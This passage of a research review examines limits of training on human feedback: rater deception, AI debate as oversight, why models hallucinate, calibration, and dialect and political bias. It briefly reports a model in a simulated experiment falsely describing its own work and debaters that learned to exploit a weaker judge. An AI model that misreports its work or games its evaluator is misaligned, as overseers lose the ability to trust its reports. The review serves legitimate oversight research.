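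DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same comparisons. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, which is unrealistic. The theory also assumes that what raters see depends only on what happened, so it leaves out the danger that a chat model will describe its own work falsely, as the model in the simulated booking experiment did.

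One possible remedy is to account for raters' beliefs when training the reward model. In four small tests with a simulated rater, this produced the best policy in three cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. The method requires developers to know what raters believe about events they can't see. Even then, developers can't use comparisons to infer separate values for two events that always look the same to raters. Lang and colleagues therefore also suggest paying for full observation in some cases, or finding ways for raters to question the model about what they missed.

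### Critiques and debate

A second model can also help raters by finding errors for them. It can critique an answer, or two models can debate which of two answers is right. Debate depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Wen and colleagues reviewed such methods in 2024 and found that most studies had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, although Saunders and colleagues had done so in a 2022 study of critiques.

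The largest recent test of debate with human judges is mildly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main condition, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, which the team used to imitate ordinary RLHF, participants questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, whether true or false.

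Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. But random guessing would have been right half the time, so the debate group started out worse than guessing, and more than half of its gain only brought it up to 50%. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80. With groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could also be chance.

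Combining judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants' answers and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Discussion among participants after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Individual judgements with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. Developers could train only on confident judgements, but this may fail against a model that has learned to persuade. In Wen's experiment, raters were fully confident in more of the model's wrong answers to reading questions after it was trained.

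Other studies from 2025 also had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with participants who held either mainstream or sceptical views. People who read debates judged 70.1% of claims correctly, while AI judges given personas and beliefs judged 78.5% correctly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two experiments, one that showed people opposing arguments and another in which a model guided their research. Neither gave people an overall advantage over consulting a highly accurate model.

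Debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work notes that debate outperformed consultancy when debaters had a text hidden from the judge. When debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently outperform judges answering alone. This favours debate for problems like the hidden installation error, provided the opposing model can see the full record of what the agent did.

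In Carro's experiment, the debaters were not trained to persuade their judges. Training them on the judge's decisions could lead to overoptimisation, as it can with a reward model. The same review cites a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which a weaker model judged the debates. Training made the debaters more accurate at mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the judge.

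## Why models stay inaccurate and overconfident

Language models also make confident errors unrelated to persuading a rater. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included a request for context or an admission of not knowing.

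Inaccurate and overconfident answers can begin in the base model, before any human feedback. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" then encourage developers to keep models that guess. Raters may also prefer answers that sound confident, and of these three causes, only this one is a flaw in human preferences.

### False statements from error-free text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, Kalai's team proved that a base model will produce false statements even if its training text contains none. Their proof relates generating statements to classifying them as valid or invalid.

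Take a test set in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random picks from all E plausible falsehoods. A language model can act as a classifier if one labels a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The theorem is

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration, the match between confidence and how often the model is right, in a weak sense. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training text contains them.

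The factor of 2 has two sources. First, each falsehood above the threshold makes up only 1/(2E) of the test set, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E. Second, if valid statements below the threshold make up a share s of the training text, a calibrated model must also produce statements below the threshold about s of the time. The valid ones have a total probability of at most V/E, because each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest must be false.

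Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. Every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels them all invalid and gets half the test set wrong. Here δ is zero, and the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is almost identical. DeepSeek-V3 behaved much like this when Kalai's team asked it for Kalai's birthday three times, giving three different wrong dates although the team had told it to answer only if it knew.

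A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no such errors. But the training text rarely contains that answer, so its δ would be large, whereas training to predict text pushes δ towards zero. The theorem therefore applies to base models and doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. OpenAI's article on the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), stresses that models can abstain.

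### Rare facts

Some errors, such as misspellings, disappear with more training because the correct text follows a pattern. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn each one only from text that mentions it. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in a sample of text appear only once, then about 20% of further birthday mentions will be for people whose birthdays weren't in the sample. A calibrated base model has to guess those dates and will nearly always be wrong. Country capitals appear so often that the minimum error rate by this reasoning is zero, and models seldom get them wrong.

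The exact bound subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N) / √N for a training set of N examples, plus small terms for calibration and the number of possible answers. With a million examples, this correction alone lowers the 20% by about 12 percentage points, to about 8%. With 100 million, it is only 1.5 points. The proof also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. Kalai's team admit this is unrealistic, though they expect more errors where the assumption fails.

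*PhantomBench* (2026) reviews several studies in which models fabricated more about concepts that were rarer in their training data. It also tests models on concepts that do not exist, so any confident description must be false, and finds that the models behave much as they do with rare concepts.

Some hallucinations have causes other than rarity. Models have often invented books and articles, although authors and publishers mention real ones in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such references less reliably than a database would. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives text in tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word in its reasoning, answered correctly.

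### New facts in supervised examples

Supervised training can teach a model to assert things it has not learned. The people who write example answers often know facts that were rare or absent in the base model's training text. Their answers are true, but a model trained to imitate them learns to answer such questions whether or not it has learned the facts.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues trained a model on questions and answers, varying the share that contained facts new to the model. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned the new facts, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had previously got right. In their review, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination falls at first and then rises, so the damage depends partly on how long training continues.

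### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report plots the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to an option, against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, so options it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the expected calibration error rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

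The reweighting formula shows how training can make a model overconfident even without any preference for a confident tone. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% probability and option B 40%, and A is right in 60% of such cases. If the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B, training at β = 1 raises A's probability to about 80%. A is still right in only 60% of such cases, so the model is now overconfident.

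A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate, however. The model that gave every birthday a probability of 1/365 was perfectly calibrated and almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues expect a good assistant to lose the kind of calibration used in their theorem, because it should abstain where the base model would guess. The GPT-4 plots are also old, and they are based on probabilities that chatbot users don't see.

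### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A model with a 40% chance of being right scores an average of 0.4 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Even a guess at someone's birthday has a small chance of earning a point, so a model that always guesses will on average outscore an otherwise identical one that sometimes answers "I don't know".

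Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers out of 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair answer that contains factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

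Accuracy alone can hide how often a model hallucinates. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, its older o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and gave no answer to 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and gave no answer to 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it made nearly three times as many errors.

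A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. To encourage a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t, a grader can deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The model with a 40% chance would then expect 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points from guessing and should abstain. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.)

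Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, because how confident a model should be before answering depends on the stakes. For example, an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. They also want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties, since a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

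This explanation for why hallucination persists depends on benchmark scores shaping finished models, and the evidence for that is mostly indirect. Vempala, who co-wrote the original work, described it as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The experiment added in 2026 tests whether a scoring system favours a cautious technique, but not whether developers would then adopt that technique.

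Tan, Lin and colleagues offer more direct evidence from training in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026). They trained copies of a small model on mathematics problems, rewarding one copy only for right answers and the others also for stating their confidence accurately. The copy rewarded only for right answers was the most overconfident. This result concerns automatic checks of correctness, which reward guessing even when no human judges the answers.

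Right-or-wrong grading also explains guessing better than it explains a confident tone. "Possibly 10 September, but I'm not sure" would usually get the same mark as "10 September", so adding the doubt wouldn't lower a model's score. Kalai's team acknowledge that sorting every answer into right, wrong or abstaining leaves out such hedges. The confident tone may come more from the text models imitate and the answers raters prefer.

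### Raters' trust in assertive answers

Human feedback has reduced some kinds of hallucination, as in InstructGPT. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that preference training makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But critics say raters detect errors less reliably when a false answer sounds confident.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether assertive writing hides factual errors from human raters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They instructed models to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with those the researchers found by checking more carefully. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Overall preference ratings also gave too little weight to factual errors. The researchers found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes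 answers more assertive than their improved quality justifies.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this bias. It relies on earlier work for this claim. The preference probably depends on the raters' instructions, as InstructGPT's needless hedging suggests.

### Reward models and stated confidence

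*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of models in which only one had gone through preference training, with either PPO or DPO. Each model rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The models with preference training gave mostly high ratings, while the others used more of the scale.

To look for a cause, the team took answers from a public test of reward models and made two copies of each, identical except for an added line stating a random confidence level, from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. When the team attached high confidence to worse answers and low confidence to better ones, the reward models scored the worse answers higher much more often.

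The reward models therefore reward confidence separately from quality. This isn't direct evidence of what raters like, because the usual preference datasets contain few answers with confidence numbers. The reward models may have generalised from raters' choices between assured and hesitant wording, or inherited an association between confidence and quality from their base models.

The effect on training was also less clear than the reward models' bias suggests. Leng's team write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, the expected calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. With Mistral 7B it rose in most comparisons, usually only slightly.

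A model's calibration error can fall because its accuracy improves, even if its stated confidence doesn't drop. On school mathematics problems solved with written reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% after PPO, and its calibration error fell from 44 to 26 points. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 98% before training and nearly 100% afterwards.

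### Calibrated rewards

Leng's team tried two ways to remove the bias. The first was to retrain the reward model so that it gave higher scores to confident copies of preferred answers and to unconfident copies of rejected answers. The second left the reward model alone and changed the reward during PPO:

new reward = R + 2 × (R − running average) × (s − 0.5)

R is the reward for the answer with its confidence number removed, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8.

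These are the expected calibration errors for Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning first:

| Test | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 20.8 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

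Both methods reduced overconfidence, and accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of ordinary PPO. They helped least where overconfidence was worst, in mathematics without written reasoning. There, the model answered only about one question in ten correctly and still had a calibration error of at least 80 points.

Neither method requires correct answers, which saves the expense of collecting them but limits what the methods can fix. If raters preferred a convincing falsehood, the retrained reward model learns to reward high confidence in it. The adjusted reward is also linear in s, so the model earns the most by stating 100% confidence when its expected reward is above average and 0% when it is below average. It has no incentive to state 60% when it has a 60% chance of being right.

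### Scoring rules for honest confidence

Scoring rules that encourage a model to state its actual chance of being right are called proper scoring rules. The best known is the Brier score, under which a model that states confidence c loses (1 − c)² points if its answer is right and c² if it is wrong. With a 40% chance of being right, it would lose 0.24 points on average by stating 40%, and 0.49 by stating 90%. For any chance p of being right, the average loss is smallest when c = p.

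However, the Brier score used alone also rewards deliberately wrong answers. A model that answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence is certain to be wrong but receives no penalty. Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

Adding a point for each right answer solves the problem if the Brier penalty is small enough. With honest confidence, a chance p of being right earns on average

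p − k × p × (1 − p)

where k is the weight of the Brier penalty. At k = 1 this equals p², so a better chance of being right always earns more. At k = 2 it equals p × (2p − 1), which is negative for any p below 50%. A model with a 40% chance would then expect to lose 0.08 points by trying, and could avoid the loss by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Tan's team compared these rewards on mathematics problems and on reading questions from which they had randomly removed some of the source texts:

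| Reward | Reading: easy | Reading: medium | Reading: hard | DeepMath: easy | BigMath: easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 53% | 95% |
| Right answers and Brier, k = 1 | 63% | 42% | 20% | 51% | 95% |
| Right answers and Brier, k = 2 | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 95% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the reading questions, the k = 2 reward did the most relative damage on the hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up when it was unlikely to be right. The same reward did no harm on BigMath but reduced accuracy on DeepMath to zero, so testing on BigMath alone would not have revealed the problem.

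With k = 1, the model was well calibrated on BigMath and lost little or no accuracy. But a reward with sound incentives can still fail in training. A hybrid of the Brier score and a logarithmic score has the same theoretical protection, yet it reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. These experiments used models with only about 2 to 4 billion parameters, so larger models may respond differently.

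The k = 1 reward is closely related to the penalties Kalai's team proposed. Suppose a model gets the same question at every threshold t from 0 to 1 and answers only when t is below its stated confidence c. If each threshold has weight 2 × (1 − t), a right answer earns a total of 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong answer loses c². These totals equal the k = 1 reward. Tan and colleagues prove a more general version. A model trained to state its confidence honestly can therefore also abstain at whatever level of risk a user chooses.

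These methods require a reliable judgement of whether each answer is right. In mathematics, an automatic check can provide it. If raters judge the answers instead, they would have to recognise confident errors, which they tend to miss.

### The cost of withheld answers

A model that abstains will sometimes withhold an answer that would have been right. Kalai and colleagues measured this on SimpleQA in February 2026 by having each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise.

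The following percentages come from the published scores, so they may be off by a point because of rounding:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with check | Wrong with check | No answer with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

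The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but every model also gave fewer right ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 percentage points and its error rate fell by 30. The check is therefore worth using with GPT-5 if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. For Gemini, the threshold is about half. All four models would score lower with the check on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

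The team also told the models how much credit they would receive for abstaining. The models abstained more often when the stakes were higher, but not often enough. When the scoring was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

A smaller comparison suggests that a model can avoid many wrong answers by abstaining, while losing few right ones. When Kalai's team told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it answered 21.8% of questions correctly and 76.7% incorrectly. Without that instruction, the figures were 16.0% and 20.8%, or about 6 fewer right answers and 56 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. But users might not welcome this default behavior, since the model declined to answer 63% of the time.

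### Hallucination rates in recent tests

Without the check, the four larger models gave wrong answers to between 28% and 47% of SimpleQA questions. Their ranking depends on whether the measure includes questions they declined. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers to a similar share of all questions, but Claude declined a third of the questions and was wrong on about 45% of those it answered, compared with 28% for Gemini. Kalai's team used default settings and did not design the experiment to compare models.

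These figures are a poor guide to everyday use. SimpleQA typically tests facts that few people ask about, such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Scores also depend on the settings. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that some models come close to 100% accuracy on this test, presumably using web search. Kalai and colleagues judge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, citing the system cards for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

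Medical tests have found widely varying rates of inaccuracy. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* tested models on analysing the causes of safety incidents. Experts found fabricated or inaccurate information in 11% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29% for Grok 3, 32% for GPT-4o and 61% for o3. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* tested newer models on patients' questions about a hip disease. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest observed hallucination rate and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no hallucinations, but the differences between models were not statistically significant. With only 36 answers per model in each language, a model with no observed hallucinations could still have a true rate of up to about 8%.

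In another medical test, the models' stated confidence was little help in finding their errors. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were, if anything, slightly less accurate when they reported higher confidence, though neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

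## Social and political bias that remains after training

Social bias is often a pattern across many answers, unlike an invented birthday, which is an error in a single answer. If a model recommends Greg for a manager's job and Jamal for a clerk's, a rater may see nothing wrong, because each recommendation could be reasonable on its own. The bias becomes visible only if the model repeatedly makes the same choice between candidates who differ only in name.

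### Three kinds of bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three things. The first is stereotyped association, which links a group with a trait or topic, such as women with weddings. Researchers measure this by asking a model to pair words, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to words like "lazy" after texts by different kinds of people. The second is unequal treatment, which means different decisions about people whose cases are otherwise alike. Researchers measure this by changing only a name or a dialect and comparing the decisions. The third is a lean in opinions, which is a tendency to answer political and moral questions more like some groups than others. Researchers measure this by giving the model survey questions and comparing its answers with the public's.

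Training can reduce bias in a model's associations, its decisions about people, or its opinions without changing the other two. For associations and decisions, a natural standard is that the social group involved should make no difference, but opinions have no such standard because any answer agrees with somebody.

### Why raters miss unequal treatment

The learned reward depends on one prompt and one answer. Unequal treatment is a difference between a model's answers to two prompts, for example

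gap = P(convict | statement in dialect A) − P(convict | same statement in dialect B)

Nothing in the training objective refers to this gap, so training can change it only indirectly.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers about hiring contain an ethnic insult, and that raters give these answers a reward 3 points lower than the rest. At β = 2, the reweighting formula cuts the share of insulting answers to about 0.03%. Suppose the model also gives the better job to the white candidate in 70% of answers. If raters find either choice acceptable, both get the same reward, and the share stays at 70% however strong the optimisation. If raters slightly favour the usual choice, by 0.1 points, the share rises to 86% at β = 10, although they would prefer that choice in only 52.5% of comparisons.

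### Judgements about speakers of a dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for prejudice in prompts that never mention race. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy", for example, and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that a model gave to various adjectives after each.

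The team tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the team asked about African Americans directly, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text showed that a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling could not adequately explain the result. Results were similar with unpaired tweets, which differ in content as well as dialect.

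Dialect also affected decisions. The models were less likely to match speakers of African American English with any job, and least likely to match them with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English in 68.7% of cases and speakers of standard English in 62.1%. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard English. These percentages come from comparing the probabilities the models gave to fixed outcomes. A chat model that can answer freely may well reply that a tweet is no evidence of a crime, so the figures show that dialect biases the models' judgement but don't measure how often it would cause harm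 in use.

To see what human feedback changes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. The table gives the average favourability of each model's top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Adjectives associated with | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named directly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

(The first figure comes from the team's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). An online copy of the journal article omits the minus sign, but the reported test statistic fits only the negative value.)

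Overt descriptions improved a great deal, while the small change in covert ones could easily be chance. The gap between the two more than doubled, which the team describes as feedback training exacerbating the discrepancy. The gap widened only because overt descriptions improved, since the figure for covert ones also rose slightly. The team also writes that models trained with feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but its direct comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 found no significant difference in strength. The improvement also can't be attributed to raters alone, because GPT-3.5 had gone through supervised training as well.

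Hofmann and colleagues think overt prejudice fell because people recognise it and developers train against it. Common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and Standard American English equally. Larger models processed African American English better and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice.

### Models that pass explicit tests

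InstructGPT showed no clear improvement on two tests of social bias, but later models did much better on such tests. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 ambiguous questions, such as which of two unemployed people hadn't worked hard enough to keep their job. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked the information. It also wrote about different social groups with similar sentiment and treated them much alike in yes-or-no decisions.

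The team then tried an indirect test on GPT-4 and seven other chat models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2-Chat. The model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two group labels after each. For groups a and b and the words stereotypically linked with each,

bias = share of a's words that fit a's stereotype + share of b's words that fit b's stereotype − 1

The bias score is 0 if the labels are unrelated to the stereotype and 1 if they follow it perfectly. In one response, GPT-4 labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", a bias of 1. In another, it assigned five sciences and two humanities to boys, and the reverse to girls, for a bias of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Across the eight models, responses showed biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

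In a second test, the models had to make decisions. For example, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. The models' decisions again followed most of the stereotypes, though less strongly than their word associations did. The models refused to make about 20% of the decisions but didn't refuse any of the word lists.

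The bias was weaker, but still present, when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. It agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, and 100% of the time that she should study the humanities. Across the single-person questions, GPT-4 agreed to unfavourable assignments 85% of the time for members of marginalised groups and 59% of the time for others.

Bai and colleagues suggest that human feedback may amplify bias in relative decisions because raters make relative judgements. But raters compare two answers to a prompt, which is quite different from comparing two people. The researchers tested no base models, so they can't tell whether training increased the bias or only failed to remove it.

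### Do word associations predict behaviour?

Psychologists have long disputed whether implicit associations predict what people do, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge the same dispute about language models. In their data, each one-unit increase in GPT-4's word-association bias multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If the probability of such a decision were 50% at a bias of 0, it would be 73% at a bias of 1.

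This evidence is weaker than it appears. To pair each association with a decision, the team had GPT-4 do both tasks in one response, so it made each decision just after writing out the associations. The decisions also involved the same names, weddings and offices as the word lists. The team admits that this may limit how well the test reflects ordinary use. Summarising one CV for an employer, for example, is a very different task.

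The words themselves cause another difficulty. Bai's strongest racial results used "black" and "white", which are also colours. The associations were smaller with African names, and there were none with Asian or Hispanic names. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, examined this with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, which share the same pre-training:

| Stereotyped responses | Base | Tuned |
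|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a stated stereotype about "black" | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Random choice would give 50% in the second row. Training almost eliminated explicit agreement but made the negative pairing much more common. The tuned model gave the negative pairing only 38.5% of the time when the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, but 93.6% of the time when they explicitly presented the words as colours, about as often as with no hint.

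Sun and colleagues infer that the tuned model reads "black" as a colour and so does not apply whatever it learned about avoiding racial bias. Measurements inside the smaller Llama 3 8B support this. The tuned model's activations for "black" and "white" in the word lists represented colour, while the base model's represented colour and race about equally. When the team replaced the tuned model's activations with ones from a prompt explicitly about race, the rate of negative pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

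The team regards this as a kind of race blindness that lets prejudice through. But the model may pair "black" with "agony" because English uses the colour for grief and menace, without making any judgement about people. The low rate with names fits this interpretation, so the 91.4% shouldn't count as a measure of how the model would treat a Black applicant. Neither objection affects Hofmann's dialect results, which used no colour words and no prior word-association task.

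### Whose opinions models match

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls. They compared the probabilities of each model's answers with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. For each question,

match = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

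The distance is the average number of steps that the answers in one set would have to move along the scale of options to turn that set into the other. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options and the model always picks the second, the match is 0.67. If the model always picks the fourth, the match is 0.

The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback:

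| Group | Base model | Trained with feedback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Training changed which groups the model matched best, from moderates to liberals and from people on low incomes to people on high incomes. It also weakened the model's match with all four groups. The model became more liberal only in the sense that its match with liberals fell less than its match with moderates.

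Much of the loss in match came from the trained model's certainty. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while people disagree even within a party. If 60% of a group agree with a statement, a model that agrees 60% of the time has a match of 1, and one that always agrees has a match of 0.6. Santurkar's team therefore also compared the model with each group's most common answers. The model's answers came close to those of liberals and moderates, with more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, so its political lean was not just an effect of its certainty.

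The lean did not extend to every subject. On religion, the same model was closest to conservatives. Feedback also did not always produce the lean. After training, the match between AI21's j1-grande and very conservative people fell slightly, from 0.805 to 0.778, and its match with very liberal people hardly changed. Instructing models to answer as a member of a group improved the match modestly but did not remove the differences between groups.

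These results concern American opinions and multiple-choice answers. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the lean appears when models write freely. Developers had tried to teach models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, but the multiple-choice format prevented this, and the trained models chose the option to refuse as little as 1–2% of the time.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan et al., 2024) looked beyond the United States and found that training created gaps between English dialects and between countries' opinions, but also improved performance in several languages. A developer who tested only American English would have missed both effects.

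### The dispute over a neutral baseline

To call a model's opinions biased, one needs to say how an unbiased model would answer. Suppose 90% of one party's voters and 30% of the other's agree with a statement. A model halfway between the parties would agree 60% of the time. A model that matched the whole public might agree more or less often, depending on the size of the parties and the views of people in neither party. A third might decline to answer, although Santurkar and colleagues consider that even a refusal expresses an opinion. If the statement is that the climate is warming, a developer who cares about truth would want the model to agree every time.

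Santurkar's team offers its measure of how closely a model matches public opinion as a way to find groups that the model misrepresents, and warns developers against training models to maximise it. A model that matched public opinion perfectly would also reproduce the public's prejudices, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

Truthfulness and political balance also conflict in reward models. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on datasets meant to teach truthfulness, and the models tended to score left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The training labels recorded whether statements were true, not whether raters approved of them, so raters' political preferences are unlikely to be a direct cause.

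Several other explanations are possible. The datasets may contain more falsehoods that are popular on the right than on the left, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to anything that resembles them. The underlying language model may have associated left-leaning wording with reliable sources before the reward model was trained. Or true statements may be more common on one side of the questions the datasets cover, in which case removing the lean on those questions would make the reward model less accurate. If the first explanation is right, a better choice of false statements would reduce the lean without making the model less accurate.

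### Text, raters and developers' instructions

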